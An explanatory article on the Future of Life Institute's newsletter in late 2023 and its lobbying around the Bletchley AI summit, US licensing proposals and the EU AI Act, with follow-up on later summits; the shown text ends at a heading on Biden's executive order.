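# The Future of Life Institute newsletter in late 2023: the Bletchley summit, the EU AI Act and US policy

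## What was the newsletter, and what did its late-2023 issues cover?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US-based non-profit that campaigns to steer powerful technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, away from large-scale disaster. It sends a monthly newsletter to tens of thousands of subscribers. From July to December 2023, the newsletter followed three attempts to govern advanced AI: an international summit at Bletchley Park in England, a series of Senate meetings and a presidential order in Washington, and the last negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. FLI was lobbying in all three places, so its newsletter covered these events from the perspective of an organisation that wanted particular outcomes.

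Five people founded FLI in 2014, including the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In 2023 Tegmark was president and Aguirre executive director; FLI's *Our people* page now lists Aguirre as president and chief executive and Tegmark as founder and chair. Elon Musk paid for the first research grants. The largest donor by far is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who made an unconditional gift in 2021. FLI reports on its *Finances* page that it takes no money from governments, big technology companies or firms trying to build artificial general intelligence. Several of its staff were involved in the events of late 2023: Mark Brakel, the director of policy; Risto Uuk, who led its EU research; Landon Klein, the director of US policy; and Hamza Chaudhry, who worked with Klein on recommendations to American lawmakers.

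### The pause letter and its six-month review

FLI owed most of its fame that year to the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to it quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols. A week later, FLI explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that AI research in general could continue, as could the use of products already on the market.

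The letter did not define "more powerful". Lawmakers who later needed a measure mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Ten thousand chips that each perform 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second will perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ in a hundred days. Training compute is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do, but a developer can use the hardware and the planned length of the run to estimate it before training starts.

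More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes "deeply-felt criticism" of the letter from many people who work on AI policy. It also describes a growing split, partly a matter of identity, between those most worried about the harms AI already does and those most worried about what powerful systems might do later. FLI seems to have taken the criticism seriously, as its autumn documents repeatedly promise to deal with both kinds of harm.

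In the September issue, *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, FLI conceded that "a pause never materialized" and that the race between AI companies had intensified. Outside reporting by Hurst, in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*, agreed, noting that more companies had joined in, with Meta releasing its model Llama 2 and Anthropic its Claude 2. FLI still counted the letter a success because it had started a public conversation about existential risk. Hurst offers some support for this, reporting that the letter was cited in a US Senate hearing and that the European Parliament sent a formal reply.

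Tegmark went further in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. He said he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted people to feel safe voicing a worry that might get them branded as Luddites. This explanation is convenient, since he gave it after the companies had ignored the letter, and nothing in the letter hints at it. But the clause about a government moratorium does suggest that the drafters had considered that companies might refuse.

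What FLI wanted by September was regulation. *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI Development* (2023), the statement it issued for the anniversary, lists three demands:

- registration of large concentrations of computing power
- a rigorous process for auditing the risks and biases of powerful systems
- licences for deploying such systems, which developers would get only by proving them safe, secure and ethical

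In the debates of 2023, licensing meant requiring developers to get official approval before training or releasing a model. A third-party audit is a safety examination by a body independent of the developer. FLI had already insisted in its letter that outside experts do this work.

These proposals were not entirely new, since the March letter had also asked for dedicated regulators, tracking of computing power, auditing and liability for harm. The main change was the audience, from laboratories to legislators. The proposals also differed in substance, because the letter would have stopped training, whereas a licence for deployment applies only once the model exists. Tegmark wanted an "FDA for AI", after the US drug regulator, and Albergotti asked him whether testing the finished product would be too late. Tegmark answered that in biology, dangerous research is regulated as well as drugs,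 through secure laboratories and government oversight. Applying that approach to AI would require a licence for training too, which the September list did not ask for.

Tegmark had not given up on a pause either. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter still thinks a pause is needed* quotes him as saying that agreement on safety standards "will naturally cause the pause", since companies would have to wait until their models met them. Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist who signed the letter, was less pleased with the half-year than FLI was. He complained in FLI's statement that there had been much talk and many photo opportunities but no new laws.

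### Format and readership

Anyone can sign up for the newsletter, and FLI's sign-up page lists no price. Maggie Munro, who works on FLI's communications, signed the July 2023 issue, which was the first FLI sent from a new mailing platform.

Most issues open with two to four lead stories, followed by a round-up of policy news and then FLI's own appearances, publications and podcasts. Next come a single piece of new research, with a short paragraph on "why this matters", and a reading list. The advocacy is easiest to miss in the research item. Three of the five research items described ways to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules, and in November FLI argued from such a finding that "meaningful regulation" was needed.

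The last regular part is an item on nuclear history, usually under the heading "Hindsight is 20/20". September's item covered Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false. October's covered Vasili Arkhipov, who refused to let his submarine fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. November's covered Able Archer, a NATO exercise that Soviet intelligence mistook for preparation for an attack. The July and August issues marked the anniversaries of the first nuclear test and of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. December's issue had no history item.

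FLI printed its subscriber count at the top of every issue. The March issue, *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), listed 25,000+, and the June issue, *Our Most Realistic Nuclear War Simulation Yet* (2023), published on 5 July, listed 28,000+. The count was 29,000+ in the July issue, 40,000+ a month later and 41,000+ from October. The list therefore grew by about 4,000 in four months and then by about 11,000 in one. FLI did not explain the jump, but it came straight after the change of platform, so a merger of lists or a new way of counting may account for part of it. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) repeats the figure of over 40,000, and the December 2024 issue, *2024 in Review* (2024), lists 43,000+. These are FLI's own rounded counts of subscribers, not of people who opened the email.

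### The six issues, July to December 2023

The July issue, *Hollywood Talks AI*, led with FLI's short film "Artificial Escalation", in which the United States and China build AI into their nuclear command systems and accidentally go to war in 2032. The second story covered the Hollywood writers' and actors' strikes. Two later items covered AI policy: a Senate hearing at which Bengio, Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified, and the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI.

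**August.** *'Imagine A World' is out today!* opened with a podcast series about eight hopeful versions of 2045. FLI then reported American polling, including a finding that 64% of voters would support a policy of licences, safety evaluations and independent audits for advanced models. The question combined all three measures, so the result doesn't show how many people wanted licensing. The policy round-up covered a planned UN advisory body on AI, a British parliamentary committee's call for quick regulation, and the date of the UK summit, along with Tegmark's view that the summit's success depended on inviting China.

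The **September** issue followed its review of the pause letter with FLI's recommendations for the summit, which included "urgent government intervention, including through hard law", meaning rules that a state can enforce. FLI's *Protect the EU AI Act* dismissed the alternative, voluntary commitments and codes of conduct, as a weak substitute for mandatory regulation. The summit's key term was frontier AI, the British government's name for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The issue also reported that Britain had invited China, that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had spoken of a possible risk of extinction, and that the AI Insight Forums had begun. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held these nine closed meetings for senators that autumn.

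The October issue, *Everyone's (Finally) Talking About AI Safety*, opens with a survey of the month's regulation. President Biden issued an executive order on AI, which FLI called "a major first step". On the same day, the G7 countries published guiding principles and a voluntary code for developers. The UN named the 39 members of its advisory body, including Tallinn, and Tegmark spoke at an Insight Forum on 24 October. FLI also presented an open letter, written with the advocacy group Encode Justice, asking Congress for a tiered federal licensing regime. The issue's research item mattered for the European debate. FLI's Alexandra Tsalidis read the terms of use of five big AI developers and found that the terms gave businesses using the developers' models no enforceable assurance of quality or accuracy.

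The November issue, *Save the EU AI Act*, led with a campaign. The Act was in trilogue, the closed negotiation in which the European Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission settle the text of an EU law. Talks had stalled over foundation models, which are large AI models that are trained on broad data and that other companies build products on. Davies (2023), writing for Euronews, gave ChatGPT and Bard as examples; the final Act uses the term general-purpose AI model. France, Germany and Italy wanted to exempt foundation models from binding rules, and FLI blamed two years of lobbying by American technology companies, along with French and German AI firms.

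**December.** *Wrapping Up Our Biggest Year Yet* (2023) begins with the political agreement of 8 December, which kept rules for foundation models in the EU AI Act. The Center for AI Safety's *Progress on the EU AI Act* confirms the date and the parties. The issue then lists the ten things FLI was proudest of in 2023, starting with the pause letter, which FLI describes as "signed by 30,000+ experts, researchers, leaders, and more". In September, FLI had written more carefully of 30,000+ signatures, including many from leading experts. FLI invites anybody to sign on the letter's web page.

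The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent each issue at or after the end of the month it covers, so an issue may not have been sent in that month. The dates below come from FLI's *Our content* archive. The mailing platform's *Archive* lists the July issue a day earlier, on 1 August.

| Issue | Date (2023) | Stated readership | Main stories, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 2 August | 29,000+ | Nuclear war film; Hollywood strikes; films about FLI's causes |
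| August | 5 September | 40,000+ | Podcast series; US polling |
| September | 1 October | 40,000+ | Pause letter; UK summit; podcast series |
| October | 1 November | 41,000+ | Survey of AI regulation; UN resolution on autonomous weapons; licensing letter |
| November | 4 December | 41,000+ | EU AI Act; Future of Life Award; hardware partnership; film screening in Congress |
| December | 22 December | 41,000+ | EU AI Act deal; highlights of the year |

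Until September, the newsletter covered AI policy mostly in its round-up, with two or three items alongside news on climate, biosecurity or nuclear weapons. From October, it dropped the round-up and led every issue with regulation. It still covered nuclear weapons. The November award honoured the makers of two Cold War films, *WarGames* and *The Day After*, and three of December's ten highlights concerned nuclear war. Another highlight was the UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

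The newsletter hardly mentions the EU AI Act before the November issue, although trilogue talks had been due to start in July. This is perhaps because Uuk was already covering the Act in a separate FLI newsletter. FLI published its appeal on 4 December, and according to Davies the negotiators planned to finish just two days later.

FLI did not tell subscribers in any of these issues what the governments at the Bletchley summit had agreed, although it had called the summit the "biggest opportunity yet for global coordination on AI regulation". Timing also explains part of this omission, since the October issue came out on the day the summit opened, too early to report any result. But the November issue mentions the summit only in passing, through Tegmark's press quotes and a podcast with Brakel, and the December issue gives it one line among the year's highlights.

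## What did FLI ask of the Bletchley summit, and what did it get?

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. FLI wanted governments to recognise that AI could cause a catastrophe, to include China, and to commit to binding rules. The governments recognised the danger and China took part, but they left binding rules to later summits.

### FLI's requests

FLI addressed its requests to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in September 2023, in *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023). The document gave the summit three aims:

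- a common understanding of how severe and urgent the risks are
- recognition that the problem is global and that some solutions need a unified response
- acceptance that governments must intervene urgently, with hard law where appropriate

FLI repeated these aims in the September newsletter and warned the organisers against three mistakes: letting technology companies write the legislation, turning the summit into a contest between the West and China, and discussing only existential threats or only current events.

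FLI also drafted a declaration for governments to sign. Its preamble said that AI posed risks with "potentially catastrophic consequences", that the public sector had to lead in reducing them, and that no country could contain them within its borders. Five commitments followed:

1. to meet again in six months, and every six months after that
2. to spend more public money on AI safety research
3. to develop national AI safety strategies
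4. to set up a working group that would design a global agency for advanced AI
5. to encourage leading companies to share information with Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, a government team studying the most advanced models

Most of the substance of FLI's proposals was in the national strategies. FLI wanted each country to set safety standards, with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and to require third-party audits before a potentially dangerous system went into use. Each country would also monitor anyone with a large concentration of computing power, improve cybersecurity at the leading companies and adapt its liability law to AI. It would restrict open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, if they exceeded a certain level of capability. FLI reasoned that training a powerful model takes enormous computing power but altering a finished one may take only consumer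 hardware, so someone who obtained such a model could adapt it for cyberattacks or for designing pathogens.

The document ended with a roadmap. The working group would have its blueprint ready for a second summit, which FLI suggested holding in May 2024, and Britain would act as the agency's temporary secretariat. The agency would identify risks, promote agreement on standards and help to enforce them. National governments would forbid the deployment of any model that failed its audit. They would also map large computing clusters and the chip supply chain, make developers report large training runs, and eventually license those runs. This went further than FLI's statement that month for the pause letter's anniversary, which asked for licences only at deployment.

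FLI asked Britain to invite all the major powers to the summit, including China, India and Brazil. It also asked Britain to balance company views with those of academics and civil society, and to bring forward its own AI law. It asked China to brief the other powers on its new rules for generative AI, and the EU to brief them on its AI Act. It urged the United States to fast-track binding legislation, and urged both the United States and China to talk openly despite their rivalry.

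Although FLI campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, it asked Britain to keep them off the summit's agenda. It explained that a treaty process was already emerging elsewhere, and that covering too many issues could hold up progress on civilian AI.

### What governments agreed

On the first day, 28 countries and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The British government described the wider discussions in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). A smaller group of governments and companies met on the second day to discuss testing, and Britain published the outcome as *Safety Testing* (2023). The table compares these three documents with FLI's main requests.

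| FLI's request | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of catastrophic risk | Adopted | The Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| China's participation | Adopted | China endorsed the Declaration but not the testing plan |
| A summit every six months | Partly adopted | South Korea and France agreed to host the next two, with no fixed schedule after that |
| More public money for safety research | Partly adopted | Governments planned to invest but named no joint sum |
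| Mandatory third-party audits | Partly adopted | Companies agreed to independent testing, but no rule required it |
| Information for the UK taskforce | Partly adopted | Companies agreed to let its successor test models before release |
| Monitoring of computing power | Absent | Delegates discussed computing power mainly as a resource that countries need |
| Limits on open-source models | Absent | Delegates debated the risks and benefits without agreeing on limits |
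| A working group on a new global agency | Absent | The Declaration relies on existing forums and future summits |
| Licensing of large training runs | Absent | None of the three documents commits anyone to it |

Two of FLI's smaller requests were also met. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published their safety policies a few days before the summit, and military AI was not a main subject on either day.

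These matches are weak evidence of FLI's influence, because the British government's own objectives, published on 4 September, already included a shared understanding of the risks and a process for international cooperation. FLI's distinctive aim was binding law, and the Declaration is cautious about regulation. Its signatories agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach and accepted that their approaches may differ.

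FLI's ideas did reach the discussions, however. According to the summaries of the first day's meetings in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), one group concluded that company policies "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate". Another group, which discussed loss of control over AI, found that current models posed no existential risk but that the evidence could not rule one out for future models. It also raised the possibility of a pause in some aspects of frontier AI development, seven months after FLI's letter had called for a pause. A third group noted that nobody can withdraw a dangerous open-source model after its release.

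The chair's summary listed several "more ambitious policies" for later summits, including giving voluntary commitments a legal footing and presuming some models dangerous until their developers had proved them safe. The second is close to the licensing FLI wanted.

The testing plan was the most practical result. The summary describes it as an agreement on "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". The testing statement itself is weaker. In it, ten governments and the EU "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in the ability to test models, and to share results where they can do so safely. The statement also lists ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI. It gives no government the power to stop a release, whereas FLI's roadmap would have kept a model that failed its audit off the market.

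Two new public bodies were to develop the tests. Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of the same name within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* from CSIS, a Washington think tank, the British institute would test models and do research, while the American one would turn NIST's existing guidance on AI risk into practical steps that federal agencies could use in their rules. Singapore set up a similar body at about the same time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*.

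The countries also backed a report on the state of the science. Yoshua Bengio would chair it, advised by a panel from the countries at the summit. The report was to summarise existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI without recommending policies, which probably made it easier for governments with very different views on regulation to support it.

### The dispute over inviting China

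FLI's most persistent request for the summit was that China attend. In September, its newsletter reported China's invitation with the words "As encouraged by FLI". FLI seems to be claiming some credit, but the newsletter offers no evidence that its advice changed the decision.

China's invitation was controversial in Britain. The Spectator's *Sunak's Bletchley Park gamble pays off* (2023) mentions protests from "Sinosceptics". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, answered such objections in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He accepted that China's misuse of surveillance technology was a legitimate concern, but argued that global principles would mean little without China's signature and that leaving China out would not slow its AI development. Julian David, who ran the trade association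 techUK, had wondered whether like-minded countries would do better alone, but decided they would not.

FLI's own argument was narrower. In the FLI podcast episode *Mark Brakel on the UK AI Summit*, FLI's director of policy argued that because loss of control and misuse threaten every country, governments could find common ground on these risks even if they disagreed about most other AI policy. Brakel also feared that China and the United States would otherwise build rival processes, each with its own group of countries.

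Britain seems to have compromised on China's participation. Brakel recalled that until about three days before the summit, China was invited only to the first day. Chinese officials then gained access to the second day too, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired one of the first day's discussions. China agreed to the general principles but was not a party to the main practical arrangement, a testing statement that covers national security risks and the sharing of test results.

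### FLI's verdict on the summit

Subscribers learned little of this from the newsletter. In the October issue, FLI mentioned only campaigns connected with the summit: a British poll for the advocacy group Control AI, in which a majority supported government regulation of AI, and an open letter calling for an international treaty. In November, FLI named three news outlets that had quoted Tegmark but didn't include what he said. Readers who wanted FLI's assessment had to find it in the press or on Brakel's podcast.

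Brakel recorded the podcast on the morning of the second day, and FLI published it on 17 November. He called the shared statement on catastrophic risk a milestone and was pleased that the next summit would follow in six months, as FLI had asked. He also pointed to American and Chinese officials sharing a stage, which he thought neither Washington nor Beijing could have arranged. But he said "we also shouldn't celebrate everything yet", noting that the summit had created no hard law and no agency to enforce it.

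Brakel was less impressed by responsible scaling, in which a company promises stronger safety measures as its models become more capable. He thought such promises useful but narrow, because they do not require anyone to register a model or settle who is liable for the harm it does. The interviewer suggested they might be the most that was politically possible. Brakel replied that nobody had expected a government summit on AI safety nine months earlier, so this was a poor time to settle for the minimum.

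Brakel was also more tentative than FLI's September document about the measures governments had not adopted. He called open-source AI possibly the toughest question in the field. He still wanted to restrict the most dangerous models, much as states restrict information about building nuclear weapons, but he thought there would probably be no limits on many of the models that people feared would be restricted. He favoured starting global institutions with the countries that develop the riskiest systems, because waiting for all 193 UN members would take too long.

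### Critics and defenders

More than 100 trade unions and civil society organisations called the summit a "missed opportunity" in an open letter. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* reports that they objected that it focused on speculative risks rather than existing harms, excluded workers and gave large technology firms too much influence. Abeba Birhane, an adviser at the Mozilla Foundation, argued that talk of extinction has no scientific basis and helps developers avoid responsibility for the damage their products do now.

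Martin supported the summit but shared some of this worry. He recalled that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, and had given too little attention to the faulty software behind everyday data theft. His point was about limited resources, so it applies even if the larger danger is real. The British government replied in the chair's summary that addressing frontier risks does not exclude addressing present harms. That is true in principle, but the programme favoured frontier risks. Of the first day's four discussions about risks, three concerned misuse, sudden advances and loss of control, and only one covered issues such as crime, elections and inequality.

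FLI had anticipated this complaint. Its proposed programme began with two scandals involving simple algorithms: Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the authorities falsely accused parents of fraud. FLI suggested speakers from both countries, but it also proposed sessions on catastrophic accidents and misuse, so its programme would not have satisfied Birhane. Russ Shaw of London Tech Advocates, a technology industry network, defended the emphasis on the future, saying governments usually get "caught up in the here and now".

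The complaint about companies also had some basis. They took part in the session on testing their own products, and Sunak ended the summit by interviewing Musk in public. FLI had warned against letting companies write the rules, and Martin raised the related danger that large firms might welcome regulation because it keeps smaller competitors out. He still thought governments needed to work with the companies investing billions in AI. There was also a practical reason to include them, because no law gave the British institute access to new models and it needed their consent. FLI was in an awkward position because it had a seat at the summit while many groups that shared its distrust of the companies did not.

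Few people disputed that the agreements were non-binding. Martin said they lacked detail, but argued that the word "summit" had raised false expectations of a treaty and that the real alternative was no meeting. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, noted that even concrete announcements had been far from certain beforehand. David of techUK told Computer Weekly that the process would fail if it became "a showpiece every six months" without practical results.

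### From Seoul to Geneva

The second summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, in the month FLI had proposed. Bengio's group presented an interim version of its report, and 16 companies from four regions signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In November 2024, several countries' safety institutes met in San Francisco as a new international network and agreed to work together on research, testing and guidance. The full *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025. Thirty countries, the OECD, the UN and the EU backed it, according to Bello (2025), who led FLI's work on the summits.

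FLI reviewed this record in *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025), published days before the third summit, in Paris. It found "meaningful steps forward" at national and international level. The progress was real, but the review makes it look greater by changing what FLI had asked for. It lists FLI's recommendations for Bletchley as a common understanding of the risks, recognition that they are global, and a unified global response. The 2023 document mentioned the unified response under its second aim. Its third aim was urgent government intervention, including hard law. The review omits this third aim, on which the summit achieved least.

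FLI still wanted countries to put the Seoul commitments into legislation, and it called for red lines on dangers such as AI systems that copy themselves or seek power. But it now asked France to "persuade" leading companies to accept independent verification, whereas the 2023 draft had asked governments to make audits mandatory.

The Paris summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, went badly from FLI's point of view. The French hosts had named it the AI Action Summit, and leaders talked mostly about innovation and investment. Slaughter and May's *In conversation with Faculty AI* notes that the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that many civil society organisations that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed. Tegmark, quoted in the Taipei Times (2025), called vague pledges "a step backwards" and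 wanted the summit at least to address the concerns in Bengio's report. The same article complained that the Bletchley and Seoul commitments were still voluntary, when they should have become requirements to test new systems and share the results.

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, which produced another declaration. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), which Bengio co-authored, credits the Paris and Delhi meetings with drawing in more countries and notes that hosts are named through 2028. But it finds that the series still depends on informal arrangements, the host's preferred agenda and an improvised secretariat. Its proposals include two tracks, so that wider participation does not crowd out work on frontier AI. FLI had recommended much the same before the Paris summit.

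FLI had wanted a summit every six months to keep pace with the technology. Seoul came about six months after Bletchley, but the next two gaps were roughly nine and twelve months, and the gap before the next summit, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, will be sixteen. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) gives the Geneva summit's expected cost as about six million Swiss francs. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, is in charge of carrying out its objectives.

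Governments have not created the global agency in FLI's draft either. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that the meeting brought together several thousand people from more than 170 countries. Participation was far broader than at Bletchley, but the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, whereas FLI wanted an agency that could help enforce safety standards.

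## What did FLI want from Washington, and how did it judge the executive order?

FLI wanted Congress to require a licence for the most capable AI models, but Congress passed no such law. On 30 October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to tell the government about their largest models but did not require them to ask permission. FLI praised the order in one sentence of its newsletter, but rated it rather poorly in a scorecard dated the same day as the order.

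### Tegmark at the Insight Forums

Schumer ran the AI Insight Forums with a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. Between 13 September and 6 December 2023 they moderated nine forums with more than 150 experts, and they invited all their colleagues to attend. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI came to the first forum, along with union and civil rights leaders. The other eight covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risks, and national security. The four senators hoped the forums would inform legislation, which Senate committees would still have to write.

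FLI's newsletter covered the forums only briefly. The October issue has one sentence on Tegmark's appearance. It includes his view that innovation and safety can coexist if government oversees AI, but none of his proposals.

Those proposals are in the *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), which Tegmark submitted to the second forum, on 24 October. He divided AI into three classes. Narrow systems do one task or work in one field. Controllable general-purpose systems handle many tasks about as well as the brightest people, and may surpass them in some fields. Uncontrollable systems, often called superintelligence, far exceed people at almost every cognitive task. Tegmark argued that the first two classes could deliver nearly all the benefits people expect from AI, so society could do without the third.

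He defined the third class as systems that people cannot understand or control, so it is easy to conclude that nobody should build them. A regulator would find it harder to tell, before training, which class a planned model will belong to, and the statement includes no test for that.

Tegmark argued mainly that regulation protects innovation, citing Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Engineers at the company that made the faulty mechanism had found the flaw but had not told customers. Tegmark argued that proper audits and training would probably have prevented the accident. Instead, public fear and hurried new rules made reactors so expensive that the United States authorised no new ones for over 30 years.

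The example is awkward for FLI because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed that reactor. FLI's scorecard, published within a week, gave the Commission full marks as a regulator. Tegmark could fairly reply that oversight at the time was too weak, but then the lesson is about how well a regulator does its job, which a licensing system doesn't guarantee.

He made five recommendations:

1. Require independent audits and a licence before deployment, both for highly capable general-purpose systems and for narrow ones in high-risk uses. The developer would have to prove the system suitable.
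2. Set mandatory cybersecurity standards, and make companies register large purchases or rentals of computing hardware and large training runs.
3. Create a central federal authority for general-purpose AI.
4. Make developers liable for harm, and clarify that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI output.
5. Spend more federal money on safety research and on ways to measure risk.

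The first recommendation is by far the most demanding. Auditors would examine a developer's safety plans before training, weigh the danger of publishing the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and keep monitoring the system after release. But Tegmark also told the senators that researchers had much work to do before they could reliably understand and predict even the most advanced models of the day. Some models already on sale might therefore have failed to meet the burden of proof, if it were read strictly.

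In the Washington Examiner article *Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*, Tegmark welcomed the bipartisan mood but said Congress "needs to walk the walk and pass the laws". He also said that when he tried to raise superintelligence at the forum, another speaker recommended leaving it out.

### The case against licensing models

Six weeks later, the eighth forum took up catastrophic risk directly, and two of its speakers opposed much of what FLI believed. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the investment firm AI Fund, argued in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that governments should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. He compared a model to an electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can go into a dangerous medical device or a weapons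 laboratory, so lawmakers regulate devices and weapons rather than motors. He thought training compute was just as poor a measure of risk as horsepower. He preferred to judge an application by its purpose and reach, with stricter duties for a product with 100 million users than for one with 100.

This would spare small companies and catch many ordinary harms. It would do less about a dangerous model that somebody steals or publishes before it becomes a product, one of the cases that worried Tegmark.

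Ng also estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century. He put the chance that a leading system adopts such a goal at under 1 in 1,000, the chance that other AI systems fail to stop it at under 1 in 100, and the chance that it gains the means at under 1 in 100:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

The multiplication works only if each number is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have already happened. A system able to pursue such a goal would presumably also be unusually good at avoiding detection and acquiring weapons, so the second and third numbers may be far too low. Raising both to 1 in 10 makes the result a hundred times larger. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable, and he wanted government agencies to do it properly, which was close to Tegmark's fifth recommendation.

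Ng also accused large companies of exaggerating the dangers to get licensing rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, and non-profits of doing so to raise money. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), had told a Senate subcommittee in September that his company supported a licensing regime. This is some evidence for Ng's claim about companies, but it doesn't show why Microsoft wanted licensing. Ng had interests of his own, since he invests in AI companies.

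Hodan Omaar (2023) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, objected to the language of the debate. She compared talk of "God-like AI" with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She argued that halting physics for that reason would have been a mistake. The two cases differ greatly, however, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had themselves signed a statement on the risk of extinction from their technology.

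Omaar did not dismiss the risk, however. Since experts disagree and policymakers cannot tell who is right, she proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define artificial general intelligence (AGI), build tests for it and prepare a response in case anyone developed it. Companies would take part voluntarily. FLI wanted the government to act before AGI existed, whereas Omaar's institute would mainly warn of it afterwards.

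### The licensing letter and the polls

The day after Tegmark's forum, FLI and Encode Justice, a youth movement with nearly 900 members, published *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), addressed to the four senators and four members of the House of Representatives. It proposed a licensing system for general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrow AI, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would check for bias, manipulation, loss of control and help with making weapons. The developer would have to show that a system was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its benefits outweighed its risks.

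The letter suggests a federal body similar to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. This is an odd model for licensing, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the agency mostly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. The drug regulator that Tegmark usually cited is much closer to what the letter describes.

FLI and Encode Justice took the idea of licensing from two senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley. The senators' plan, reproduced in the AI policy archive AGORA as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would require companies making sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent body. To get a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit them, and people harmed by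 AI could sue.

The framework is milder than the letter because a developer could satisfy it by running the right programmes, while FLI and Encode Justice also wanted proof that the model itself was safe. The framework also doesn't sort models into tiers. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but Congress never enacted the plan.

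FLI could argue that voters were on its side. In July, Anthony Aguirre (2023) had called for the federal government to have the power to impose a pause and said that the public favoured a pause by five to one. The August newsletter added figures from a YouGov survey for the new Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, in which 86% of voters believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, 82% wanted slower and more deliberate development, and 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. These are large majorities, but the questions are easy to agree with. Someone may think that AI "could" cause a catastrophe and still consider it very unlikely, and these answers don't show how much voters care about AI compared with other issues.

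FLI also reported a Pew Research Center finding that the number of people mostly concerned about AI had risen "by 14%" in nine months. Pew's share of Americans more concerned than excited rose by 14 percentage points, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The relative increase was 37%, so FLI's wording understated the change. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, by the state legislators Bahner, Elkins and Priestley, also cites the Pew figure.

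### Biden's order

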